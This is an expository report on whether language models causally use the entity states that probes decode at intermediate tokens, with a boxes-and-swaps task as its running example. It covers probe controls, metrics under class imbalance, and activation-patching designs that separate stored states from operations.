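# Whether language models use the entity state that probes decode at intermediate tokens

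## What does it mean for a model to use an entity's state at a token?

Entity tracking is the ability to follow how things change over the course of a text. For example, a reader who learns that a key is in a drawer, and then that somebody moved it to a coat, knows that the key is now in the coat. A thing's *entity state* is what is currently true of it, according to the text so far. Language models can also track entities to some extent, and interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, want to know how.

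One of researchers' main tools is the *probe*, a small classifier that they train to predict a label from a model's internal activity. Probes can often decode an entity's state in the middle of a text, at the word that mentions the entity or changes it. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that word, but not that the model uses it later to answer a question. Stating this difference properly requires some picture of how information moves through the model.

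### Positions and layers

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. The computation such a model does on a prompt can be laid out as a grid, with a column for each token position, a row for each layer, and a vector (a long list of numbers) in each cell. In the bottom row, the vector encodes little more than the token itself. Each layer then revises it, so halfway up the column for "sock", the vector may encode a good deal about the surrounding sentence. Researchers call this vector, as it is updated from layer to layer, the *residual stream*.

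Information moves between columns through attention. At each layer, the model scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, then adds to the current vector a mixture of information from the earlier vectors, weighted by those scores. If h(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l, attention carries information from h(i, l) into h(j, l+1), where j is i or any later position (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026, *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*). Information therefore never moves to an earlier position or a lower layer. A question cannot affect the vectors of the story that came before it, and a result that first appears at layer 20 of one column cannot reach layer 10 of another. The model turns the vector at the top of the final column into probabilities for the next token, which are its answer.

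### The boxes task

Much of the work on entity tracking uses a test from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). Each story has seven boxes, which can hold up to three objects each, drawn from a set of 100 (such as a book, a rock or a brain). A prompt describes what the boxes contain at the start, lists up to twelve operations that add, remove or move an object, and ends with "Box N contains". The model has to name everything in that box and nothing else. Kim and Schuster ask about every box at the start and after every operation, which makes 91 questions per story.

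They also required that no single word or phrase be enough to determine an entity's state. An earlier test had instructions like "Drain the fourth beaker", after which the beaker is empty whatever it held before. The boxes task therefore has no operation that empties a box.

Of the models that Kim and Schuster (2023) tested without further training, only the GPT-3.5 models could do the task to any real extent. The best of them still got a box's full contents right more than a quarter of the time after seven changes to it. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports the ability in far smaller models, at least when tested on ordinary narratives.

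The running example is a smaller version of the task from *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026), which adds a swap operation that the original lacks. In the example, Box R contains the rabbit, Box S contains the sock, and Box T contains the toy. The prompt then gives an instruction to swap the items of R and S, followed by a question about what R contains. It ends with "Answer:", and the correct continuation is "sock".

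*Mention tokens* name an entity or one of its attributes, such as "R", "rabbit", "S" or "sock". *Update tokens* make up the phrase that changes a state, which here is the whole swap sentence, including its full stop. The "R" and "S" in that sentence are both mention tokens and update tokens. The *answer position* is the last token of the input, here the colon, from which the model predicts its answer. Every position before it is an *intermediate position*.

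### What a token can carry

Attention gives the vector at the full stop ending the swap sentence access to everything earlier in the prompt. Among other possibilities, that vector might carry the words of its own phrase ("swap", "R", "S"), the operation (R and S exchange contents), or the resulting state (the sock is now in R, the rabbit is in S, and the toy is still in T).

These are easy to confuse, especially with some phrases. Suppose Box 2 holds a clock and a jar, and the text says to remove the jar from Box 2. At the end of that phrase, a probe decodes that the jar is gone. This is true of the new state, but it also follows from the phrase alone, so a probe could get it right from a vector with no information about the clock. The model has combined the phrase with the earlier text only if the vector encodes "Box 2: the clock". The swap is a clearer case because it names no object. "Sock"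 can't be inferred from "swap R and S" without the opening sentences, so if a probe decodes "R: sock" at the full stop, the model has used those sentences to compute it.

### Decodable and causally used

An entity's state is *decodable* at a token if a probe can recover it from the activations there, on held-out examples, better than suitable controls. The controls guard against a probe that learns the task by itself or relies only on the surface words. The state is *causally used* at a token if the computation that produces a given answer reads it there, so that changing it there changes the answer as predicted.

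Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes a similar distinction, drawing on the philosophy of cognitive science for three criteria for when a part of a model represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible in principle for the part to misrepresent the property. The part may be the residual stream at one layer and one position, which is the case this report considers.

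Harding uses a probe to test whether an activation h carries information about a state Z. That information is H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows h. A probe's expected loss is never lower than H(Z | h), so a low enough loss guarantees that h carries a good deal of information about Z.

Testing whether a model uses information about a property Z requires an intervention. The experimenter alters the activation so that every plausible probe for Z becomes less certain, while probes for all other properties give nearly the same predictions as before. If the model's output gets worse, the model was using the information. Harding acknowledges that no experimenter can check every plausible probe, and suggests training several as a sample.

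The definition of "causally used" above is stricter, because it requires the answer to change *as predicted*. Many crude alterations to a vector will make a model's answer worse. If an experimenter rewrites "R: sock" as "R: toy" at the full stop and the model then answers "toy", that is much stronger evidence of use. Harding also describes an intervention of this kind, which pushes the probes towards a chosen value, but does not require it in the test for use. In practice, experimenters usually replace the vector with one from a second prompt in which the state is different.

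Being decodable and being used can come apart in both directions. For the full stop in the running example, and the question about Box R, there are four possibilities:

| | The model reads the state here | The model does not read it here |
|---|---|---|
| **A probe finds "R: sock"** | Rewriting it as "R: toy" turns the answer to "toy" | The answer stays "sock", which the model gets by another route |
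| **The probe finds nothing** | The state is present in a form the probe misses | The state is absent, or hidden and idle |

The lower left cell is consistent with Harding's account, on which a model can use only information that is present, because a probe can miss information that is there. Probes are usually linear, and the model may encode the state in some other way.

The upper right cell is the problematic case, and it occurs in real models. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found two tokens in the removal phrase where a probe on CodeLlama-13B can detect that an object is no longer in its box: the object's name and the box's number. Erasing the signal at the name made the model include the object in its answers again, but erasing it at the number did not.

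The way models are trained partly explains why a model would compute something that it then ignores. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which training can produce a feature at a position. The feature may help to predict the next token. It may help with later predictions, at positions that attend back to this one (pre-caching). Or the computation may be useful at other positions and also run at this one, because a transformer applies the same parameters at every position (circuit sharing). In one of the paper's toy tasks, the opening tokens were random, so the feature "most frequent token so far" did not help predict them. Probes still found the feature there, but did substantially worse when the training procedure blocked pre-caching or circuit sharing.

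Only pre-caching gives a direct reason to expect computation at later tokens to use the entity state. How much pre-caching models do on ordinary text seems to depend on their size. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found little in models like GPT-2 and a non-negligible amount in larger ones.

Use is also relative to a question. Suppose the full stop carries a complete record of all three boxes. The model might use that record to answer a question about R, but answer one about T from the word "toy" in the opening description, since T's contents haven't changed. Finding that the record has no effect on the answer about T therefore doesn't show whether the model uses it for R. Harding defines use relative to a task and even to a single input. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that criteria tied to a task make claims about representation less general,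 which weakens their explanatory value. That may be a fair objection for representation, but it is hard to see an alternative for use, since an intervention can only show its effect on a particular answer. Experimenters can, however, vary the question. Oh and Demberg do this in an appendix, where they repeat the same intervention and ask in turn about R, S and T.

### Why the last layer is a dead end

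The architecture implies that the top cell in every intermediate column of the grid cannot affect the model's later answer. Later positions read h(i, l) through attention in layer l+1, so they never read h(i, L), where L is the last layer. The model uses h(i, L) only to predict token i+1, which a fixed prompt already contains. At the full stop after the swap, for example, the model uses this vector to predict how the next sentence begins, and overwriting it with random numbers would not change the answer about Box R.

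Finding "R: sock" with a probe in that cell is therefore not evidence that the model uses the state. The same information may well be present lower in the column, where later tokens can access it, but showing this takes separate evidence. Failing to find the state in that cell is not evidence against use either, because the model could use it in the middle layers and the state could fade by the top.

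This matters for at least one published result. Tang and colleagues probed for updated box contents at the box numbers inside operation phrases and found almost nothing. When their probes predicted that an object was present, the prediction was right 13% of the time for CodeLlama-13B and 15% for Llama-3.1-70B. But they trained these probes only on the last layer, because the late layers had given the best results at the end of the prompt. The last-layer vector there produces the answer, so one would expect it to contain the state. At an intermediate token, the last-layer vector is the only one that cannot affect the answer, and the state could still be in the lower layers, which they did not probe there.

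The argument applies only to the output of the last layer. Later positions can still use the vector that goes into that layer, h(i, L−1). The argument also assumes that the model is reading a given text. When the model generates the text itself, the top vector selects the next token, which then becomes input to the first layer. This channel is narrow, as Tirosh and colleagues point out, because one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits at most. Some designs also feed high layers back in on purpose. The argument fails for the model in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020), where each position can draw on every layer of the positions before it.

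The same constraint applies in a milder form at every layer. If a state forms at layer 30 of a 40-layer model, later tokens can use it only in the layers above 30.

### Eager and lazy

There are two hypotheses about how the model arrives at "sock" when it answers. The *eager* hypothesis is that the model computes the new state when it reads the swap, stores it at the update tokens, and retrieves it when it reads the question. The *lazy* hypothesis is that the model leaves the original pairings unchanged, stores at most a record of the operation, and computes the result only after it reads which box the question is about. Oh and Demberg call these global state update and retrieval-conditioned rebinding.

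They define the contrast precisely using *binding IDs*, internal markers that an entity and its attribute share. Suppose R and the rabbit carry marker 0, S and the sock carry marker 1, and T and the toy carry marker 2. An eager model replaces the list of pairings with a new one, in which R goes with the sock and S with the rabbit. A lazy model keeps the original list and represents the swap as a rule that turns 0 into 1, turns 1 into 0, and leaves 2 unchanged. To answer a question about R, the lazy model starts from 0, applies the rule to get 1, and retrieves the object with marker 1 from the opening description.

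The two hypotheses are hard to tell apart because both need the operation. If we copy in the activations at the full stop from a prompt that swaps R with T, the answer may well change to "toy" under either hypothesis. A better test keeps the swap the same but copies the activations from a prompt in which S held a cup. If the model stored the new state at the full stop and reads it from there, it should now answer "cup". If the full stop carries only the operation, the model should still answer "sock".

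Tang and colleagues test a stronger version of the eager view, in which a single vector encodes the final contents of *all* the boxes, whichever one the question is about. A model could be eager without such a vector, for example by storing R's new contents at the "R" of the swap sentence and S's at the "S". Evidence against such a vector is therefore not by itself evidence against eager storage. A model might also be eager about some operations and lazy about others.

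Eager updating over a long story can require many layers. To apply a second swap to the result of a first, the second swap's column has to read that result from a lower layer than the one it writes to. Applying updates one at a time therefore takes at least one layer per update, and a model has a fixed number of layers. Combining updates in groups can take fewer layers, but for the hardest kinds of tracking the number must still grow with the logarithm of the number of updates (given a standard assumption in complexity theory). Tirosh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to compose permutations of five items. Even with eight times the training, the models handled sequences of up to six permutations and were at chance from twelve on.

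A lazy model can't avoid this, because it has the same number of layers in which to combine everything at the end. But many prompts don't require combining so much. In the basic boxes task, every operation names the object it affects, so the last phrase that mentions the jar gives its location, and a model can find that phrase by looking back from the question. Tang and colleagues suspect that such explicit mentions leave models with little need to keep a running state.

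## What does a probe's success at a token show?

If a model is eager, a probe may be able to find the new contents at the update tokens. But a probe can also score well there when the model has stored no updated state, so a high score alone isn't enough to conclude that the model is eager.

### How a probe works

A linear probe takes one vector h, from one position and one layer, and computes

p(z | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

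where z is the label to predict, such as the contents of Box R. If z has k possible values and h has d entries, then A is a matrix with k rows and d columns, and b is a list of k numbers. Each row of A is a direction in the space of activations. The probe measures how far h points along each direction, adds the matching number from b, and the softmax turns the k scores into probabilities.

To train such a probe at the full stop after the swap, an experimenter runs the model on thousands of prompts and saves the vector at that full stop from one layer, say layer 15. The experimenter labels each vector with the correct contents, worked out from the text. An optimiser adjusts A and b until the probe gives the correct labels a high probability, while the model's weights stay frozen. Different layers and positions need separate probes. Tang and colleagues trained 100 for each layer, one per object.

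Held-out accuracy is the share of new prompts on which the probe's top label is correct. It measures whether the pattern the probe learned in training carries over to other prompts of the same kind. If most stories in the dataset don't change the contents of Box R, most held-out stories won't either, and a probe that ignores operations will still score well.

Training and scoring a probe don't involve the model's answer. Belinkov (2021) calls this disconnect between the probe and the model's behavior a main limitation of the method in the review *Probing Classifiers*. The probe's score also depends on the probe itself and its training data, as well as on the model.

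### Success without a stored state

A probe may only be picking up the words of the phrase, as with the jar removed from Box 2. Suppose the opening description puts a peach in Box 1, and the text continues "Put the watch into Box 1". Decoding the watch at the final "1" is weak evidence of accumulated state, because the phrase itself names the watch. Decoding the peach is a better test, but the vector may still encode only the opening description. A harder test uses an object that an earlier operation put into Box 1, or one that has since left it.

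A probe can also rely on something that merely correlates with the state. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category may be detecting which word is present. In the boxes task, the starting state is an obvious correlate. A story with seven boxes and two operations leaves at least three boxes untouched, so a probe that detects only the starting state will be right about those boxes.

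The probe may instead compute the state itself. Suppose the vector at the full stop encodes the boxes' starting contents along one direction and whether they were swapped along another. Let a = 1 if R started with the rabbit and −1 if it started with the sock. Let s = −1 if the text swaps the contents of R and S, and 1 if it doesn't. R now holds the rabbit exactly when a × s = 1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of a and s (plus a constant), and no such sum classifies more than three of the four cases correctly. If the four cases are equally common, a linear probe's accuracy can't exceed 75%. A probe with a hidden layer can classify all four correctly, even though the model has stored only a and s.

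In principle, a powerful enough probe could compute the entity state itself, even if the model had not. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for almost all parameter settings, a decoder-only transformer gives different prompts different vectors at the last token. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same vector. Every token is the last token of the text up to that point, so the vector at the full stop after the swap identifies all the text before it. Since that text determines the state, the uncertainty H(Z | h) in Harding's measure is zero there, whether or not the model has computed the result of the swap.

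Information in this strict sense is present too often to tell us much. The important measure is how easily a simple classifier can extract the state, which is a good reason to keep probes linear. Belinkov also reports the opposite argument, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a vector carries. That may be true, but if the vector always carries all of the information, the estimate reveals little about the model.

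### Controls

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a recurrent language model. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

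| Probe | Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one, so the high score of the probe with that layer is weaker evidence about ELMo. The last row is a different control, in which the probe gets vectors from an untrained network running on ELMo's basic word vectors. This probe is almost as accurate as the one on ELMo's second layer but less selective, which suggests that it relies more on recognising individual words. The second layer therefore seems to add information about parts of speech, even though the two accuracies are close.

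*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the baseline for probes. But a high score on random tags can reflect the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it unselective, although other tests had suggested otherwise. The score was probably high because the model's vectors encode which word is present, and the random tags depend on the word.

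Random tags for words also don't carry over directly to entity state, which depends on a whole story, so the experimenter has to identify what the probe might exploit and build a control around it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls shuffles the real labels among states from the same position, which keeps the link between position and label but removes any other link between state and label. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. An experimenter could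 do the same for boxes by shuffling an object's final locations among stories in which it started in the same box.

A simpler check is to compare the probe with a baseline that assumes nothing has changed. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) probed the model BART on stories about beakers of coloured liquid. The probe recovered 75.0% of the beakers' final contents, compared with 62.7% for this baseline and 64.9% for a probe on an untrained network. The 75.0% looks much less impressive beside those two numbers. Scoring only the beakers that changed would be more revealing, because the baseline is always wrong about them.

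The most direct control is a set of stories whose wording suggests the wrong state. Tang and colleagues wrote some to test models' answers, and these stories would also suit probes. In one kind, the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0. A probe that relies on the wording of the instruction will predict that the hat is gone, and one that detects the true state will predict that it is still in Box 3. In another kind, the peach is removed from one box and then put in a different one.

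However, CodeLlama-13B itself wrongly left out the hat in 84% of such stories, so a probe that decodes the hat as gone may be accurately detecting the model's own incorrect representation of the story. The clearest evidence therefore comes from stories where the model answers correctly despite the misleading phrase. Scoring the probe against the model's answers as well as the truth also helps.

### When 97% accuracy means nothing

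Even a suitable test can give a misleading number if one label is much more common than the other. The main example in Tang and colleagues mentions nine of the dataset's 100 objects, and three of them (the peach, the watch and the apple) end up in Box 1, which the question is about. For each of the 100 objects, a probe must answer "present" or "absent". Consider a useless probe that always answers "absent":

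| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all objects | 97 of 100 | 97% |
| Accuracy on mentioned objects | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| Recall (share of the present objects that it finds) | 0 of 3 | 0% |

Scoring only the mentioned objects helps, but not enough. If Box 1 held only one of the nine mentioned objects, a probe that always answered "absent" would still score 89%. Reporting recall would reveal the problem, since this probe's recall would be zero. Precision, the share of "present" answers that are correct, is also needed because a probe that always answered "present" would have perfect recall.

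This happened with the CodeLlama-13B probes at the box numbers. They were right about 88% of mentioned objects, almost the same as the 89% for the probes for the queried box at the last token of the prompt. But their precision was only 13% and their recall 29%, compared with 57% and 63% for the probes at the last token. The researchers had even weighted the rarer label more heavily in training to counter the imbalance.

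### Encoded but not needed

Even if a probe passes all of these tests, what it decodes may be of no use to the model. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) is the classic demonstration. It trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. One group of networks trained only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A comparison group trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

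The researchers then froze the networks and trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences. For one type of network, probe accuracy was 82.79% when the network had been trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.93% when it had been trained ordinarily, where guessing would score 50%. The probe's training and test sentences had no target verbs in common, so memorising verbs can't explain this accuracy.

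Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random vectors instead, the scores fell to about 63% but stayed nearly the same for both groups. In another experiment, the task depended only on the first letter of each string, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors encoded it less, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

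These were small recurrent and bag-of-words networks, so the results are not direct evidence of how current language models track entities. The logic of the experiment is also harder to apply to current models. A language model learns to predict all kinds of text, so almost any property is useful for something it was trained to do. The remaining question is whether the model uses the property for a particular answer.

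*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (Toshniwal, 2022) raised the same doubt about the BART results on entity state and tested it on 100 prompts about beakers. For each prompt, the model ranked candidate next sentences, some of which were impossible given the beakers' current contents. Its top choice was valid 48% of the time, compared with 45.56% for random choices (standard deviation 4.65 points). So a probe could recover three quarters of the beakers' states from a model whose predictions showed almost no sign of them.

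With only 100 prompts, the test could easily miss a modest effect. It also ranks whole sentences by probability, so an invalid sentence can rank above a valid one because its phrasing is more common. But Toshniwal also trained two versions of the model to write out the state, and these chose a valid sentence 70% and 74% of the time, so the test can detect when a model uses the state enough. The test still doesn't settle whether language models use the state that probes decode, since Li and colleagues did change BART's output by replacing its vectors for a beaker.

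*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap. When the model answered wrongly, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time. This may not be very surprising, since the model computes its output scores from that layer, and a probe could find the right answer there if it came a close second.

Inspecting the probe's weights doesn't show whether the model uses the decoded state either, because the directions a probe relies on can differ from those that drive the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found such a difference for a probe of truthfulness.

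### When a probe fails

A failed linear probe shows only that no linear rule it could learn from its training data recovers the state from the token's vector. Early studies often took a low score to mean that the model did not encode the property. The result of Nikolaou and colleagues rules this out in the strict sense, since the vector still identifies the whole text. They conclude that missing information is never the reason a probe fails.

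The state may be encoded nonlinearly, in which case a linear probe can miss it. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to do modular division, with a nonlinear output layer in place of the usual linear one. In some runs, the output layer produced the right answer about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same vectors did so about 20% of the time.

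The paper argues that such cases should be unusual in standard transformers, because attention and the output layer pass information through linear maps. This argument covers features that a linear map can decode. But attention can also copy a nonlinear code unchanged to a later position, where the nonlinear parts of later layers can decode it. So when a linear probe fails at an intermediate token, the model may still encode the information there nonlinearly and use it later.

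The state may also be at another layer. This could be true of the box numbers, since Tang and colleagues probed only the last layer. Or the state may be spread over several tokens. After the swap, the vector at "sock" might encode that the sock started in S, and the vector at the full stop might encode that R and S have traded places. Neither vector contains "R: sock", but the model can compute it from the two together. Giving a probe both vectors doesn't resolve this, because a successful probe may have combined them itself.

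A probe's failure at one token is more informative if the same kind of probe succeeds at another token. The probes for the queried box did much better at the last token of the prompt than at the box numbers, so their failure at the box numbers is probably not due to their design or a lack of training data.

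## How does an interchange intervention test whether a state is read?

The usual test of whether a model reads a state is an *interchange intervention*, which many papers call *activation patching*. It replaces an activation in the middle of a run with one from a run on another prompt, where the entity's state is different. If the model reads the state from that activation, its answer should change in a way the experimenter can predict.

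### Running the patch

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a general recipe. For one token position i and one layer l, it comes to five steps:

1. Choose a base prompt and a source prompt that differ in the state of interest and match in as much else as possible, including the number of tokens.
2. Run the model on the source prompt and save the vector at position i after layer l.
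3. Run the model on the base prompt, and overwrite its vector at the same position and layer with the saved one.
4. Let the rest of the run proceed as usual.
5. Compare the answer with the model's answers to the two prompts without a patch.

If the model gets either prompt wrong, it may never have had the right state to copy. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) therefore keep only the items for which the model answers every prompt correctly.

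The patch leaves the vectors of earlier tokens as they were in the base run. At a patched full stop, the layers above the patch can therefore still attend to the preceding sentence about swapping R and S, and partly undo the patch. This is one reason to repeat the experiment at every layer.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of copying matters. Copying an activation from a prompt the model handles correctly into a corrupted one tests whether the activation is enough to restore the right answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original activation is necessary for the right answer. When both prompts are ordinary stories with different states, a patch partly tests both, because it removes one state and supplies another.

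### Two scores

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of prompt pairs in which the patched model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) make the prediction exact by writing the hypothesis as a small program. They make the same replacement in the program and in the network, and count how often the two outputs agree. For the boxes, the program might have a variable for the contents after the swap. If we give this variable its value from the source prompt, the program outputs the source prompt's answer, and the patched model should too.

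IIA misses any effect too small to change the answer. The *recovery score* picks these up by using the logits, which are the model's scores for each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. Let D be the logit of the base prompt's answer minus the logit of the source prompt's answer. Then

recovery = (D_patched − D_base) / (D_source − D_base)

A recovery score of 0 means the patch had no effect on D, and a score of 1 means it moved D to its value on the source prompt. Suppose the base answer is "sock" and the source answer is "rabbit". If D is +4 on the base prompt, −4 on the source prompt and +3 after the patch, recovery is (3 − 4) / (−4 − 4) = 0.125. The model still answers "sock", so this pair counts as a failure for IIA, even though the patch moved D an eighth of the way to its source value.

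Logits are better than probabilities for this purpose because the same change in a logit can produce very different changes in probability. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

The recovery score can be misleading when a patch breaks the model. If "sock" and "rabbit" then get the same low logit, D is 0 and recovery is (0 − 4) / (−4 − 4) = 0.5, although the patch gave the model no information about the rabbit. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the individual logits as well. Thavarasa and Sukumar count a changed answer only if the two candidate answers together still have a probability of at least 0.30.

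### Patching the full stop after a swap

In the running example, the rabbit starts in box R, the sock in S and the toy in T. The base prompt swaps the contents of R and S. The source prompt has the same opening description but swaps the contents of S and T. We patch the full stop after the swap and ask about each box in turn. The questions come after the full stop, so we can use the same saved vector for all three.

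| Question | Answer if the model reads a complete state at the full stop | Answer if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| What does R contain? | rabbit | sock |
| What does S contain? | toy | rabbit |
| What does T contain? | sock | toy |

The middle column lists the correct answers under the source prompt, and the last column lists those under the base prompt. The answers differ for every box, so every question is informative. A single changed answer would be weak evidence that the full stop encodes the complete state, since it might encode only one box's contents.

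Even if all three answers changed, that wouldn't show that the full stop holds the state, because a lazy model that found only "swap S and T" there would give the same three answers. Oh and Demberg ran a test of this kind and found an effect mainly for one box, which they take as a sign that the full stop carries the operation. But with the pair of prompts above, a complete record of the operation would also change all three answers, so an effect on one box would suggest a partial record of either the operation or the state.

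If instead no answer changes, the full stop may well still encode the state without the model reading it there. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to interpretability methods for non-experts, says that in such cases the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, which is too strong a conclusion. The result also doesn't show that the model has stored no state, because the tokens "R" and "S" in the swap sentence still have their base vectors, and an eager model might store the new contents there.

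The next step is to patch those tokens too, first one at a time and then all together. We can learn something from patching the whole sentence only if the source prompt's swap sentence has the same words as the base prompt's. Here the source sentence has "S" and "T" where the base sentence has "R" and "S", so patching all of its tokens at the bottom of the model amounts to editing the text, and the answers are bound to change.

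### Separating the operation from the state

For example, in the source prompt already mentioned, S starts with a cup instead of the sock. The same operation then produces a different state, so the answer about R should change to "cup" only if the model reads a stored state.

Wu and Shomali (2026) ran a thorough version of this test in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*. Their prompts assigned numbers to variables, swapped two of the variables and asked for the value of one. A token attends to an earlier one by comparing its own *query* vector with the earlier token's *key*, and the match sets how much of the earlier token's *value* it takes in. Later tokens get nothing from a position except its keys and values. Wu and Shomali replaced these at every layer for the whole line containing the swap, so no token in that line could preserve the base state. Llama-3.1-8B applied the swap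 to the numbers in the base prompt in 82.0% of its answers, and gave the number from the source prompt in 1.3%.

This is strong evidence that the model doesn't read a stored *number* from the operation line, but weaker evidence against a stored state, because a state can also consist of pointers. For example, the line might encode that R now holds "whatever the text mentioned second". That pointer would be the same in both prompts, so copying it from one to the other wouldn't change the output.

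Models do use pointers of this sort. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama-3-70B stories about two characters who each fill a container with a drink. In one example, the base story mentioned beer first and coffee second, and the correct answer was "coffee". The source prompt reversed the order of the characters and used new drinks, so its answer was "tea", the first drink. When they patched the last token's vector above layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they patched it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the answer to neither prompt. At those layers the vector must have carried something like "the first drink", which is beer in the base story.

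The same trick works for the swap. Suppose the source prompt says that R contains the egg, T contains the mug and S contains the cup, in that order, and then swaps R and S. After we patch the full stop in the usual base prompt, the answers depend on what the full stop carries and the model reads:

| What the full stop carries | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contents (R: cup, S: egg, T: mug) | cup | egg | mug |
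| Pointers (R: third object, S: first, T: second) | toy | rabbit | sock |
| The swap as a pair of names (R and S) | sock | rabbit | toy |
| The swap as a pair of positions (first and third) | toy | sock | rabbit |

No two rows are the same, so asking about all three boxes can tell the four apart. But the third row matches the answers without a patch, so we would also see it if the model read nothing at the full stop.

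The opposite design resolves this by pairing prompts that have different operations but the same resulting state. For example, the source prompt could put the rabbit in T, the sock in R and the toy in S, in that order, and then swap S and T. The sock ends up in R, the rabbit in S and the toy in T, as in the base prompt. Copying a stored state should therefore not change any of the three answers, whether the state consists of contents or pointers. Copying the operation "swap S and T" should change the answers to "rabbit", "toy" and "sock". If a model reads the state, its answers should change with the first kind of source prompt but not the second. If it reads only the swap of two named boxes, the reverse should happen.

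*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) applies both designs to questions that chain ten facts together, using a model that runs the same block of layers several times. It reports that copying an intermediate entity from another chain redirected the later steps. When the other chain had reached the *same* entity through different relations, the model kept its original answer in more than 98% of cases, even when the patch replaced the whole vector. The vector therefore affected the answer almost entirely through the entity it represented, rather than the relations used to reach it.

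Thavarasa and Sukumar use the same principle to separate a condition from an answer. Their rule tells the model to output "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise, and the number in the base prompt is greater than 5. Two of their source prompts reverse the rule, so a true condition gives "cat" in the first and a false condition gives "dog" in the second. Patching the last token in Gemma-3-4B at layers 20 to 22 changed the answer in 0% of cases with the first source prompt and in 97% to 100% with the second, so those layers carry the condition. At layer 23 the figures were 99% and 0%, so the vector there carried the answer word. Without these prompts, the results at layers 22 and 23 would have looked much the same.

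### Reading a map of positions and layers

Researchers usually run the patch separately at every position and layer and display the results as a heat map. Each column is a token, each row is a layer, and the colour of a cell shows the IIA or recovery score for the patch there.

If the source prompt has "cup" where the base prompt has "sock", patching that token in the lowest row replaces one word with the other, so a strong effect there shows only that the word matters. At a token that is the same in both prompts, such as the full stop, patching the lowest row can't have any effect. An effect higher in that token's column means that the state there contains relevant information from earlier tokens and that the model later uses it.

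The effect of patching a mention token normally fades in later layers. Suppose the answer position reads "sock" from the opening description at layer 20. Patching in "cup" at layer 10 changes what it reads, but patching it in at layer 25 is too late because the answer position already has its own copy of "sock". On the map, the effect stops in the "sock" column and continues in the answer position's column.

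In Thavarasa and Sukumar's experiment, patching the number that their rule tests changed the answer in up to 83% of cases around layers 14 and 15. It had no effect by layer 20, roughly where the last token began to carry the condition. A probe may still decode the number from its original token at every layer, and patching that token at a late layer would then wrongly suggest that the model never used the number.

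A fading effect shows when later tokens have finished reading the vector, and a different intervention can show when the vector was ready to be read. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, copy an entity's vector from one layer into all the layers above it, which cancels any further processing of the entity. They then find the lowest layer they can copy from with the model still answering correctly. For questions such as what Angela Merkel's mother tongue is, this was usually in the early to middle layers. The same method could show by which layer the vector at the full stop contains everything the model needs from it.

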